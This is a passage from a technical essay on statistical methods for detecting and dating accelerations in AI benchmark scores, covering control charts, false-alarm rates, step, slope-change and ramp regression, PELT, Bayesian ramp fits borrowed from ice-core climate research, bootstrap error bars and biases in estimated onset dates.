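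The common default of 0.5 is half the shift that the analyst wants to detect, assuming that shift is one standard deviation. If noise is normal and the possible shift is $\delta$, a new value $z$ changes the log odds of a shift by $\delta(z-\delta/2)$, so it is evidence for a shift if it is above $\delta/2$ and against one if it is below. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that using $\delta/2$ gives the shortest average wait to detect a shift of size $\delta$ of any chart with the same rate of false alarms.

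*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, reports how quickly such charts detect a shift. With an alarm limit of 5 and monitoring in both directions, a chart gives one false alarm every 465 values on average. It takes an average of 10.4 values to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 4.0 to detect a shift of two. A simpler chart that reacts only to single values more than three standard deviations from normal would take 43.9 and 6.3. For AI, the wait depends on how often models are released. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take less than a year on average with monthly releases, and about three and a half years with one release every four months. A lower limit, such as 4, shortens the wait but causes more false alarms.

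These averages assume that the old level and the noise are known exactly, but an analyst has to estimate both from past releases. If the predicted trend is too low by 0.7 standard deviations, $S$ rises by 0.2 per release on average, and an alarm usually comes within about 20 releases even if nothing has changed. Refitting the trend as new models arrive is also a mistake, because a gradual acceleration then becomes part of the prediction and is harder to detect. The procedure in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has the right order: measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and only then check whether a new model breaks it.

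### An experiment with artificial benchmarks

To test how well monitoring would work on AI benchmarks, Ho and colleagues ran their own detector on artificial data in which they knew whether growth had accelerated. They generated models whose capability grew linearly, with normal random variation, until a chosen date such as the start of 2027. Growth then sped up by a fixed factor, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate.

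In the example settings, 600 models spread over ten years each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the program discarded scores near 0% or 100%. The detector used only the remaining scores to estimate each model's latent capability. It then applied the rule described earlier, which requires a bent line whose second slope is at least twice the first. The program also estimated the date of the bend.

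Ho and colleagues varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that accelerated (25% or all). At baseline noise, with every model accelerating, the detector found a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised them.

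Noise can hide a change in growth rate for months. The example settings include random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units. If growth doubles from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, new models are about 0.05 units above the old trend after one month and 0.14 after three. If the noise is four times as large, the excess takes more than four months to reach even one standard deviation.

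When Ho and colleagues ran the detector on data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A likely reason is that the rule compares two slopes without accounting for how precisely the data determine them, and a slope fitted to a few recent models is very uncertain. Suppose a separate line is fitted to three models released a month apart, each with an error of 0.05 units. Its slope has a standard error of 0.42 units a year, so if the true rate is still 0.55, the fitted slope will be at least twice that about 10% of the time. Searching for the best date adds more chances of a false detection.

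The artificial data were also easier for the detector than real data would be. The acceleration had a single sharp bend, the shape that the detector fits, and Epoch AI concedes in its summary that real accelerations might be more continuous. The noise was normally distributed, although three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues applied to their real data rejected normality. The exact settings that produced the results are also unclear. The appendix gives 10% as the share of models in a narrow acceleration and lists factors of 2.5 and 5, while the main text gives 25% and factors of 2, 4 and 8. The main text also refers to a detailed analysis of false alarms in the appendix, but the appendix doesn't contain one.

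Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations that deserve investigation. They expect methods from time-series statistics and sequential testing to do better. Epoch AI is less careful in its summary, which advertises reliable detection of a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months but leaves out the false alarms.

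### What an alarm is worth

A false-alarm rate of 38% doesn't mean that 62% of alarms are real. That share also depends on how common accelerations are and how often the detector catches them. Assume that 20% of monitored periods contain a real acceleration and that the detector catches 90% of those. Out of 100 periods, it then correctly flags 18 of the 20 real accelerations and wrongly flags about 30 of the other 80. The probability that a reported acceleration is real is

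$$\frac{0.20\times0.90}{0.20\times0.90+0.80\times0.38}=0.37$$

An alarm therefore raises the probability of a change from 20% to 37%, so most alarms are still false. The probability after an alarm would be 62% with the lowest false-alarm rate in the experiment (14%) and 29% with the highest (54%). For 80% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 5.6%.

Under the same assumptions, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If the detector finds no acceleration, the probability that one occurred falls from 20% to about 4%. This figure depends on the assumed 90% detection rate, which may be much too high in the first weeks after a change.

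A second alarm helps only if it comes from different evidence. Two independent alarms of this quality would raise the probability of a real change to about 58%, but a second detector run on the same scores is affected by much of the same noise.

### Late alarms and early onsets

Even a detector that never raised a false alarm would usually be late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows this with a theoretical model of the tests that companies and governments use to check for dangerous abilities. In the model, the danger of AI systems rises over time, each test can reveal a certain level of it, and the estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. Since the model assumes no false positives, the estimate is a lower bound on the true danger, and an alarm can never come before the danger crosses a threshold.

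If tests reveal danger at a constant rate $k$, the chance that they have still missed the crossing when danger is $x$ units past the threshold is $e^{-kx}$. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and let danger rise by one unit per time step. With good tests, the expected delay in detecting the crossing is 0.5 steps. With a detection rate a quarter as high, the delay is 1.5 steps, and just under 10% of crossings go unnoticed over the whole range. If testing then becomes sparse above level 6, the weaker tests miss 40% of crossings. If no tests cover a range around the threshold, the crossing cannot be detected until danger has risen past that range. These numbers are illustrative, since Bova and colleagues did not estimate the rates from real tests.

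The same reasoning applies to benchmarks, except that a lucky score can cause a false alarm in a way that a dangerous act a system has actually performed can't. Detection comes later than the real onset because better models have to come out, someone has to test them, and their scores have to be far enough above the old trend.

The onset estimated after a late alarm can still be too early. The textbook chapter on control charts, which is about factory measurements, gives an example with 15 artificial values and a real shift at the eighth. The alarm sounds at the twelfth value, four values late. But the running total was last at zero at the first value, because a few high values early on kept it slightly positive after that. The usual rule therefore dates the change to the second value, six values too early.

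A ramp fitted to benchmark scores can also err in both directions. If a rise starts in month 17, the alarm may come late, in month 25, and the fit may then put the onset too early, in month 14. Waiting for more scores before declaring a change makes a false alarm less likely, but it doesn't guarantee the right date.

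## Fitting the date with step, slope-change and ramp models

When there is good evidence of a change, the analyst can fit a shape to the scores and read off its date. One equation covers steps, slope changes and ramps:

$$y_i=a+b\,t_i+d\,w(t_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of a model released at time $t_i$, $a+b\,t_i$ is the old trend, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The function $w$ gives the shape of the change and $d$ gives its size. If the scores were flat before the change, $b$ is zero.

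| Shape | $w(t)$ | Dates to find |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 before $\tau$, 1 from $\tau$ onwards | $\tau$ |
| Slope change | $\max(0,\,t-\tau)$ | $\tau$ |
| Ramp | 0 up to $t_0$, then $(t-t_0)/(t_1-t_0)$, then 1 from $t_1$ onwards | $t_0$ and $t_1$ |

The parameter $d$ is the height of the jump for a step or a ramp, and the increase in slope for a slope change, for example in points per month. The same equation works if $y$ is a log-odds or a latent capability instead of a raw score.

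For any given dates, $w$ is a list of known numbers, and ordinary linear regression gives the best $a$, $b$ and $d$. Only the dates need a search, and benchmark series are short enough for a computer to try every candidate date and keep the one with the smallest squared error.

### Trying every date

Suppose eight models come out four months apart and score 10, 12, 9, 11, 20, 29, 31 and 30%. A step divides them into an earlier and a later group, and the best-fitting levels are the two averages. With the step after release 4, the averages are 10.5 and 27.5, and the squared gaps add up to 5 + 77 = 82. The full search gives:

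| Step after release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 567 | 489 | 299 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 307 | 522 |

The step after release 5 fits only slightly better than the step before it, so the two dates are practically tied. Release 5 scored 20%, about halfway between the old level and the new one, so it fits badly in either group. It accounts for 58 of the 79.2 points of squared error when grouped with the earlier releases, and 56 of the 82 when grouped with the later ones.

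A ramp has a start date and an end date, so the search tries all 28 pairs of releases. The best ramp runs from release 4 to release 6 and has a squared error of about 7. The next best, from release 4 to release 7, has an error of 31. The ramp has one more parameter than the step, but the drop in squared error from the step's 79 to about 7 easily justifies it.

Mudelsee published this method, called ramp regression, in 2000. His companion paper in German, *Rampenregression*, explains that the squared error has no usable derivative with respect to the dates, because a ramp has corners. The method therefore tries all pairs of observation times within limits that the user sets, and computes the best levels for each pair from a formula. *Break function regression* fits a single bend in the same way.

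Mudelsee searches only the times at which he has data. He argues that this does no harm as long as the uncertainty of the dates is larger than the gap between observations. That is true of his yearly temperatures, but it may not be true of models released four months apart. A ramp can start or end between two releases, and with only one score on the rise, the data cannot determine where. In the example, these three ramps all have a squared error of 7.0:

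| Onset (in releases) | End (in releases) | Length of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.05 | 6.00 | 7.8 months |
| 4.50 | 5.53 | 4.1 months |
| 4.90 | 5.11 | 0.8 months |

Each passes through 20% at release 5, and there are no other scores on the rise to tell them apart. If the search allows any date, the best ramp runs from 3.93 to 6.17 and has a squared error of 5.2. That is hardly better than 7.0, so the dates are not accurate to two decimals. A staircase with release 5 on a level of its own also has an error of 7.0. The scores show that the rise was under way or half finished at release 5, but not whether it was gradual. Only scores from another model released in the gap, or from saved training checkpoints, could settle that.

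Plain least squares treats all scores as equally reliable. If some come from larger tests than others, the analyst can use weighted least squares, which divides each squared gap by the variance of that score's noise. Mudelsee has to estimate this variance by eye from a smoothed curve for climate data, but for a benchmark the number of questions gives a good first estimate. The analyst should calculate the variance from the fitted score rather than the observed one, because an AI model that happened to score 0% would otherwise have a variance of zero and an infinite weight.

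### Bends and smooth curves

For a slope change, trying many closely spaced dates also works. Pilgrim, in *piecewise-regression*, a Python package, uses a faster method, segmented regression, which Muggeo published in 2003. It starts from a guess $\tau_0$ and replaces the bend by an approximation that is linear in the unknown date:

$$d\max(0,\,t-\tau)\approx d\max(0,\,t-\tau_0)-d\,(\tau-\tau_0)\,\mathbf 1(t>\tau_0)$$

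The last factor is 1 after the guessed date and 0 before it. An ordinary regression estimates $d$ and the product $d(\tau-\tau_0)$. Dividing the product by $d$ gives the amount to move the guess, and the program repeats these steps until the date stops changing.

The result can depend on the first guess. In the eight-release example, a search starting at 3.5 reaches a bend at release 3.06 in one move and stays there. But a search starting at 4.5 moves to 1.19, which leaves one score before the bend, too few to fit a line. Pilgrim warns that the method may stop at a locally best solution or find none. His package therefore restarts the search from resampled data, which makes finding the best solution more likely but doesn't guarantee it. With fewer than a hundred scores, trying every date is safer.

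The slope-change model puts the bend at 3.06, almost a full release before the ramp's onset. Its squared error is 59, much higher than the ramp's, because a line that keeps rising cannot fit the last three scores.

Another option is a smooth S-curve. The University of Potsdam's *Quantify Climate Transitions Using MATLAB* fits

$$y=a+\frac{b}{1+e^{-d(t-c)}}$$

to 100 artificial values that rise from 0 to 1 between times 45 and 55, with noise of 0.1. In this equation $b$ is the height of the rise, $c$ its midpoint and $d$ its steepness. The fitted midpoint is 50.07, with a 95% interval from 49.17 to 50.97, and the true one is 50. But an S-curve has no onset, so the analyst must define one, for instance as the time when 5% of the rise is complete. With the best-fitting steepness that time is 44.2. Over the 95% interval for the steepness it ranges from 40.4 to 45.9, three times the range of the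 midpoint. Defining the onset as 1% of the rise moves it to 40.9, while 10% moves it to 45.7.

The choice of shape depends on what the analyst knows about the change. A step suits a change with a sudden cause, such as a new scoring rule, or a series with no scores between the old and new levels. A slope change suits a capability that started to grow faster and kept growing at the new rate through the end of the data. A ramp is better for a rise that has visibly ended. An S-curve works well if only the midpoint matters.

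### Several changes in one series

A long series may contain several steps, and trying every combination of dates soon becomes impossible. With 1,000 scores there are about 166 million ways to place three steps. An analyst also has to decide how many steps to allow, because each extra one lowers the squared error. The usual solution is to charge a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each step and minimise

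$$\text{squared error}+\beta\times\text{number of steps}$$

In the eight-release example, the squared error is 660 with no steps, 79.2 with one, 7.0 with two and 5.5 with three. The second step reduces the error by 72.2 and the third by only 1.5, so any penalty per step $\beta$ between those values gives two steps, one before release 5 and one after it. A common choice is $\beta = 2\sigma^2\ln n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of scores. With a variance of about 1.4, $\beta$ is about 5.8, which falls in that range.

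PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, finds the best combination without trying them all. It works through the scores in order. For each score it finds the best division of the series up to that point, using the fact that everything before the last step must itself be divided in the best way. If $F(t)$ is the lowest total for the first $t$ scores and $C$ is the squared error of one flat stretch, then

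$$F(t)=\min_{s<t}\big[F(s)+C(s+1,\dots,t)+\beta\big]$$

where $s$ is the last score before the latest step. The pruning removes any $s$ for which $F(s)+C(s+1,\dots,t)$ is already larger than $F(t)$, because a step at $t$ will then always be at least as good. The result is still exactly the best one, and if steps occur throughout the series, the computing time grows roughly in proportion to its length.

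Researchers have used PELT to find when language models' training data end. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers ran PELT on the grades in the order of the events. A model's grades should fall sharply at the date its training data end.

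For Grok-3, PELT found one drop, in December 2024, a month after the cut-off declared by its developer, xAI. GPT-OSS-120B's only drop was in September 2023, ten months before the cut-off listed in the benchmark. PELT found three drops for Mixtral-8x22B and none for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, because Qwen's scores were very low for every period.

Grok-4 had two drops six weeks apart, in November 2024 and January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues describe its performance over this period as declining progressively. PELT can only fit flat levels, so it represents a gradual decline as a series of steps, just as it splits the rise in the eight-release example. Two steps close together are therefore weak evidence of two separate events.

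Many models also had an earlier drop, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cut-offs may correspond to different phases of training. But their results list eleven models from nine companies with a drop in the weeks of 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same moment. The drops probably have a shared cause, perhaps a change at that point in the type of question or in the web text that all the companies collect. This kind of problem is visible only when the same method is run on several models.

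### A Bayesian ramp

Least squares picks one best ramp, even if many others fit almost as well. A Bayesian fit gives a probability to every possible ramp, so the same calculation also gives the uncertainty of the date. In *Decadal-scale progression of the onset of Dansgaard–Oeschger warming events* (2019), Erhardt, Capron and colleagues developed a Bayesian ramp fit for the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They applied it to about 500 years of ice-core data around each warming, with a value every two to seven years.

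Four of its six parameters describe the ramp: the onset, the duration, the old level and the size of the change. The other two describe the noise: its typical size $\sigma$ and its memory $\lambda$, which is how long a deviation lasts. Each deviation is partly left over from the one before:

$$\varepsilon_i=\rho_i\,\varepsilon_{i-1}+\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho_i^2}\;z_i,\qquad \rho_i=e^{-(t_i-t_{i-1})/\lambda}$$

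where $z_i$ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. This is first-order autoregressive noise, or AR(1). The exponent depends on the actual gap between observations, so the equation works for uneven spacing. If the memory is four months, a model released two months after another shares 61% of its deviation on average, and one released a year later shares 5%.

Three scores in a row slightly above the old level would be fairly good evidence that a rise had begun if the noise were independent. They are weaker evidence if the noise is AR(1), because one chance upward deviation can raise all three.

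To judge a candidate ramp, the program subtracts it from the data and calculates how probable the remaining deviations are, each given the one before. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. The program then multiplies it by the prior, which states how plausible each parameter value was before anyone looked at the data. Erhardt and colleagues used these priors:

| Parameter | Prior |
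|---|---|
| Onset | normal, with a standard deviation of 50 years |
| Duration | gamma distribution with a mean of 100 years |
| Old level | all values equally plausible |
| Size of the change | normal around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Size of the noise, $\sigma$ | proportional to $1/\sigma$, up to a maximum of 10 |
| Memory of the noise, $\lambda$ | gamma distribution with a mean of about 17 years |

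A gamma distribution allows only positive values, and a duration must be positive. The levels are on a logarithmic scale for every measurement except the oxygen isotopes that indicate temperature.

The posterior, the probability of each set of six values given the data, is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. No simple formula describes it, so the program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw a large sample of ramps from it. The program keeps 60 sets of parameter values at a time. In each round it proposes to move each set towards or away from another, and it accepts or rejects the move by a rule that makes it visit ramps in proportion to their posterior probability. Erhardt and colleagues ran 60,000 rounds and kept the 60 sets from every 600th round, which gave them 6,000 ramps. The onsets of these ramps form the posterior for the onset, and the middle 90% of them is the credible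 interval. Because the noise parameters also vary from ramp to ramp, the interval includes the uncertainty about the noise.

The onset became more uncertain as the noise grew relative to the jump. Using one value every seven years throughout gave practically the same results as finer data, because most of the uncertainty came from climate variations lasting several years, which more frequent measurements don't remove. For the same reason, testing more variants of one AI model would add little information about the date.

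A Bayesian fit doesn't remove the ambiguity in the eight-release example. The scores are consistent with any onset between releases 4 and 5, so how the probability spreads over that gap depends on the priors. If all onsets and end dates are treated as equally plausible in advance, the first half of the gap gets at least three times as much probability as the second half. This is because an early onset fits with a wide range of end dates, but an onset just before release 5 fits only if the rise ended almost at once. An analyst with so few scores should try several priors and report how much the estimated onset changes. The climate priors are unsuitable for benchmarks, where a rise may take six months instead of 50 years.

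### Slopes before and after the ramp

The ramp of Erhardt and colleagues is flat on both sides. Many benchmark scores creep upwards before they jump and afterwards as well. Some climate records also drift. When Slattery and colleagues examined calcium, a measure of dust, in the ice before 16 warmings, it was already moving significantly in the direction of the coming jump in seven of them. They therefore gave the ramp a slope $g_0$ before the onset and a slope $g_1$ after the end:

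$$x(t)=\begin{cases}x_0-g_0\,(t_0-t) & t\le t_0\\ x_0+\Delta x\,\dfrac{t-t_0}{\Delta t} & t_0<t<t_0+\Delta t\\ x_0+\Delta x+g_1\,(t-t_0-\Delta t) & t\ge t_0+\Delta t\end{cases}$$

Here $x_0$ is the level at the onset, $\Delta x$ is the size of the jump and $\Delta t$ is its duration. The model now has eight parameters, including the two for the noise. The priors for the slopes centre on zero and become narrower when the ramp is shallow. Without this limit, the program could treat part of the ramp as a steep slope before the onset.

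The extended model fits much better when the data have real slopes. In simulated ocean currents, which jump and then decline steadily, the flat model fitted poorly and sometimes failed. The extended model also gave narrower intervals for the onset in such cases. Slattery and colleagues tested it on artificial data with hardly any noise, and it recovered the slopes and the duration fairly accurately, except when the slope before the jump was strongly negative.

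But if the series is really flat on both sides, the two extra parameters only add uncertainty. In tests with small slopes and a lot of noise, the flat version gave narrower intervals. Slattery and colleagues concluded that neither version was clearly better and used both.

Extra parameters are a bigger problem when there are few scores. Eight releases aren't enough to estimate eight parameters. In the example, allowing slopes lowers the squared error of a ramp between releases 4 and 6 only from about 7 to 6.5, which is too little to justify two more parameters. If a slope before the jump is plausible but the series is short, the analyst can estimate the slope from similar benchmarks and keep it fixed in the fit, or fit the ramp with and without the slope and report both onsets.

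### Error bars for the date

The posterior gives one kind of interval for the date. Another comes from the likelihood profile, which needs no priors. For each possible date, the analyst refits all the other parameters and notes the squared error $R$. The interval contains the dates for which

$$n\ln\frac{R}{R_{\min}}<3.84$$

where $n$ is the number of scores and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest squared error. The threshold is the usual 5% value for one parameter. For the step in the example, the expression is 0.3 after release 4 and 10.6 after release 3, so the interval contains the steps after releases 4 and 5 and no others. For the onset of a ramp, the interval runs from release 3.7 to release 5, about five months. It can't extend past release 5, because that model already scored about 10 points above the old level. The threshold comes from large-sample theory for smooth curves, so for steps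 and corners in short series it is only a rough guide.

A third method, the bootstrap, repeats the whole fit on artificial series. Mudelsee's version for ramps takes the fitted ramp, adds random AR(1) noise with the same size and autocorrelation as the real noise, and fits a new ramp. He repeats this 200 times and gets the standard error from the spread of the onsets. Yearly temperatures in Leipzig from 1830 to 1980 gave an onset of 1889, with a standard error of 7 years. Those in Stockholm gave 1879, with a standard error of 23 years. Relative to the size of the rise, the noise was about the same in both cities, but Stockholm's rise took three times as long, which made its onset harder to locate.

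The artificial noise must have the same autocorrelation as the real noise. In his 2019 review, Mudelsee explains that the ordinary bootstrap fails when the noise is autocorrelated, because it draws the deviations one at a time in random order. This destroys the autocorrelation and usually makes the error bars too small. The moving block bootstrap avoids this problem by drawing blocks of consecutive deviations, but it needs a long series, since eight releases contain only four separate blocks of two. For short series, simulated AR(1) noise is more practical, although the analyst has to guess its autocorrelation or take it from longer series.

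A confidence interval is reliable if it contains the true date as often as its confidence level implies. *Break function regression* tested several types of bootstrap interval and found that one does this very well when there are more than 100 or 200 data points. Few benchmarks have even 10 or 20 frontier models, so an analyst of AI benchmarks should run the same kind of test on simulated series as long as the real one. None of the three methods accounts for the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong shape.

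How precise a date can be also depends on the shape. For a step of height $\delta$ with independent noise of size $\sigma$, moving the date by $k$ observations away from the truth adds about $k\delta^2$ to the squared error. Noise changes the same comparison by about $2\delta\sigma\sqrt{k}$. The true date stands out once the first amount is larger than the second, which happens when

$$k>4\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

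The uncertainty in a step's date, counted in observations, is therefore proportional to the square of the noise-to-jump ratio, $\sigma/\delta$. In large samples, when the noise is not small compared with the jump, a 95% interval extends about $11(\sigma/\delta)^2$ observations either way. If the noise is half the jump, the interval extends almost three observations each way. If the noise is a tenth of the jump, the uncertainty is much less than one observation, and only the gap between releases limits how precisely the step can be dated. Adding scores from long before the step hardly narrows the interval.

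Training cut-offs show how much the size of a drop affects the precision of its date. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell by 0.88 in December 2024, and that of the small model Gemma 3-4B fell by 0.22 in January 2024. If single grades scatter by 0.7 around their average, a value assumed here for both models, the interval at seven questions a week is about 7 questions (one week) either way for Claude and 111 questions (sixteen weeks) for Gemma. Pęzik and colleagues say that Gemma's drop remains clearly detectable, which may be true, but its date is still imprecise. The larger Gemma 3-27B had its last drop 18 weeks later, although Google declares the same cut-off for both. Most of that gap could be noise.

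A slope change is harder to date because the scores barely move at first. With $n$ evenly spaced scores, a bend near the middle and an increase in slope of $d$, the standard error of the date is roughly

$$\frac{4\sigma}{d\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose one model comes out each month for two years, and scores have noise of 3 points. If the slope rises by 1 point per month, the estimated date of the change has a standard error of about 2.4 months, so a 95% interval extends nearly five months either way. A 20-point step could be dated to within one release. Testing four times as many models over the same two years would halve the error for the slope change and cut the error for the step to a quarter.

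Pilgrim's example shows that a clear bend can still be given the wrong date. He generated 200 points with a bend at 7 and noise of size 1. His package correctly selected a model with one bend over models with none or several, but it put the bend at 6.49, with a 95% interval from 6.22 to 6.76. The estimate is almost four standard errors from the truth, which should happen very rarely, and nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake. One example doesn't show that such intervals are generally too narrow, and the package includes simulations to check them.

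### How much of the series to use

Before fitting a model, the analyst has to decide where the series should start and stop. Slattery and colleagues note that there is no objective rule for choosing this window, except that it shouldn't contain a second jump. But the choice affects the estimated date. If a score rises slowly for years before it jumps, a ramp model that is flat before and after the jump has to use the average score from those years as its starting level. Starting the window earlier lowers that average and changes the fitted ramp.

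Slattery and colleagues tested this on one jump in the simulated ocean current, using 25 different windows. In the main text of their paper, the onsets from the flat-sided ramp have a standard deviation of 16.0 years, and allowing slopes reduces it to 4.3 years. The appendix gives 24.7 and 6.4 years for what appears to be the same test, and both passages refer to the same figure. At least one pair must be wrong or come from a different version of the analysis, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Allowing slopes reduces the spread by a factor of almost four in both pairs, so it seems to help for this jump, but how much the onset varies with the window is uncertain. The test also covers only one arbitrarily chosen jump, in a record with strong slopes.

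The end of a ramp can be even more sensitive to the data range than its onset. Mudelsee's ramp for Stockholm ends in 1945 when fitted to data from 1830 to 1980. When he stopped the data in 1929, the end moved to 1894, while the onset moved by only two years. The first fit describes one long warming, and the second describes the first of two shorter ones. His checks of the residuals ruled out neither fit, and he considered them statistically equal.

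Leaving out the last two of the eight releases moves the estimated slope change from release 3.1 to release 3.8, much as in the earlier ten-release series. The best-fitting ramp still starts at release 3.9, but its end could now be anywhere from release 6 onwards.

The choice of end date can create an apparent change. In his 2019 review, Mudelsee examined the claim that global warming paused after 1998. Data up to 2013 seemed to show a pause, with large error bars, but there was no significant pause once he included the years to 2017. He recommends choosing the window by general principles, since a researcher who is free to choose it can suppress some results and favour others. For a benchmark, one principled choice is to start when the test first had results from several companies and stop at the latest release. The analyst should set this window before fitting, then repeat the fit with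 other reasonable windows and widen the error bar if the onset moves.

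## Why noisy data tend to put the onset too early

The simplest way to date an onset is to take the first score above a threshold. Suppose models released before the onset have a true score of 10%, with a standard error of 3 points, and the analyst sets the threshold at 16%. If the errors are normal, each of these models has a 2.3% chance of passing the threshold by luck. With ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is

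$$1-(1-0.023)^{10}\approx 21\%$$

and the analyst then dates the onset before the rise began. Unlucky low scores don't make up for this, because the rule ignores everything below the threshold. The exact chance depends on a detail that is easy to overlook. On a test of 100 questions it is 19% if a score has to exceed 16%, and 33% if exactly 16% is enough.

Without a false start, the rule dates the onset too late, because the score first has to climb to the threshold. Suppose releases are four months apart and the score starts to climb by 2 points a month on the day of the tenth release. The eleventh model has a true score of 18% and passes the threshold about three times out of four. If it fails, the twelfth almost certainly passes. On average, the date is therefore about 5 months late without a false start and about 19 months early with one. These errors nearly cancel when weighted by how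 often they happen, so the onset bias is close to zero even though the date is almost never right. A longer history makes the rule worse. With twenty models before the onset instead of ten, false starts happen 37% of the time and the average date is a year too early.

A simple remedy is to require two passing scores in a row and date the onset to the first. With ten models before the onset, the chance of a false start drops to about 0.5%. That figure assumes independent errors, so two variants of one model should count as a single score.

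### How a ramp fit goes wrong

A ramp fit uses all the scores, so one lucky model matters less, but a score next to the onset can still move the date. The eight releases dated earlier scored 10, 12, 9, 11, 20, 29, 31 and 30%, and the best ramp between release dates ran from release 4 to release 6. Changing one score at a time and refitting gives:

| Change to the scores | Fitted onset | Fitted end |
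|---|---|---|
| None | release 4 | release 6 |
| Release 4 up by 4 points | release 3 | release 7 |
| Release 4 down by 4 points | release 4 | release 6 |
| Release 5 up by 4 points | release 4 | release 6 |
| Release 5 down by 4 points | release 4 | release 6 |
| Release 5 down by 5 points | release 5 | release 6 |

A lucky score just before the rise looks like the start of the rise, so the estimated ramp begins earlier, whereas an unlucky score there only lowers the estimate of the old level a little. The estimated ramp begins later only if noise masks progress that has already happened, and by release 5 the score had risen by about 10 points.

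The four changes of 4 points put the onset a quarter of a release, or one month, too early on average. But if all four changes are 5 points instead, the onsets are releases 3, 4, 4 and 5, and their average is exactly right. So whether this lopsidedness produces a bias depends on the size of the noise and on where the releases fall.

A second cause is that a ramp can't have a negative duration. If a ramp really lasts 50 years and the data are very noisy, some of the ramps that fit them will last more than 100 years, but none can last less than zero. This makes their average duration too long, and a ramp that is too long starts too early, ends too late, or both. The ice-core scientist Sune Rasmussen raised this as a referee in the published exchange over *The Temporal Phasing of Rapid Dansgaard–Oeschger Warming Events Cannot Be Reliably Determined*, the manuscript that became Slattery and colleagues'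 paper on bias.

This effect grows quickly with the noise. Suppose a rise takes 6 months, and the scores alone would give a bell curve of possible durations centred on 6 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. Cutting off the negative durations raises the average to 7.7 months. If the midpoint stays fixed, the estimated onset moves 0.9 months earlier. With a standard deviation of 12 months, the average duration becomes 12.1 months and the estimated onset moves 3.1 months earlier.

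Slattery and colleagues replied that this may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it. It doesn't account for onset estimates that are too late when the true ramp is long, or for the effect of slopes before and after the ramp. They also replaced the average of the possible onsets with the median, which a long tail affects less, but the bias shrank only slightly.

A third cause can occur even without noise. If scores rise slowly before they jump, fitting a ramp with a flat line on either side treats part of the slow rise as the start of the jump. For example, if ten releases score 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 30%, the fast rise starts at release 6, but the best-fitting ramp starts at 5.7. That is more than a month too early if releases are four months apart. The fit sets the old level at 7%, the average of the first five scores, so the ramp has to start before release 6 to reach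 10% by then.

For a creep of $g$ points a month over $L$ months, followed by a ramp that rises $r$ points a month, the error is roughly

$$\frac{gL}{2r}$$

months. A creep of 0.25 points a month for two years before a rise of 2 points a month makes the onset about 1.5 months early. If the scores drift downwards before the jump, $g$ is negative and the onset comes out late.

### Steps and the ends of the series

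Estimated step dates go wrong in another way when the jump is small compared with the noise. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* (2018) shows this with 2,000 artificial series of 100 values each. The level shifts by 0.29 after 30% of the series, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8, nearly three times the shift. The least-squares dates cluster at the true date and at both ends of the series. The clusters near the ends remain even if the search excludes the first and last stretches.

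False dates are more common near the ends of the series because the search gets more independent chances to find one there. In the middle of a long series, moving the dividing point by one score hardly changes either group's average. Near an end, one group is so small that each added score can change its average a lot, and eventually some small group's average differs greatly from the rest by chance.

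False dates like these can create a bias even if they favour neither end of the series. Suppose a step comes 80% of the way through a four-year series, half of the estimates are right, and the rest are spread evenly over the whole series. The average estimate is then 65% of the way through, about 7 months too early, because there is more room for error before the step than after it. If the step came 20% of the way through, the average would be about 7 months too late. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (2018) notes that earlier simulations showed this kind of pattern in small samples, with imprecise dates for small breaks and some bias when the break isn't in the middle. Forecasters usually ask about recent changes, so any bias in their estimates is likely to be early.

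Estimators that use more than the single best-fitting date can reduce the error. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018) tests methods that turn the squared error at each candidate date into something like a probability and use the whole distribution. For small and moderate breaks near the middle of the series, these methods cut the mean absolute error by roughly half compared with least squares. The paper calls this quantity "absolute bias", but it counts early and late errors alike, so halving it doesn't show that the estimates became less early on average.

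*Estimation of a Structural Break Point in Linear Regression Models* proposes an estimator that gives more weight to dates near the middle of the series. In the example with 100 values, a date 95% of the way through gets 44% of the weight of a date in the centre. This weighting helps prevent false dates at the ends, but it could pull the estimate for a recent onset towards the middle, making it too early.

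### Measuring the bias on artificial ramps

The best measurements of onset bias come from the artificial climate series of Slattery and colleagues, in which every onset was known. The series had straight ramps and AR(1) noise, as the fitting method assumes, so any bias did not come from fitting the wrong shape of ramp, except where they deliberately fitted flat sides to sloping data. To keep the results readable, they varied the noise-to-signal ratio and only one other setting at a time, which was the autocorrelation of the noise, the slope before or after the jump, or the duration. The remaining settings stayed at standard values, including a duration of 50 years and no slope before the jump. They used about 200,000 transitions in all.

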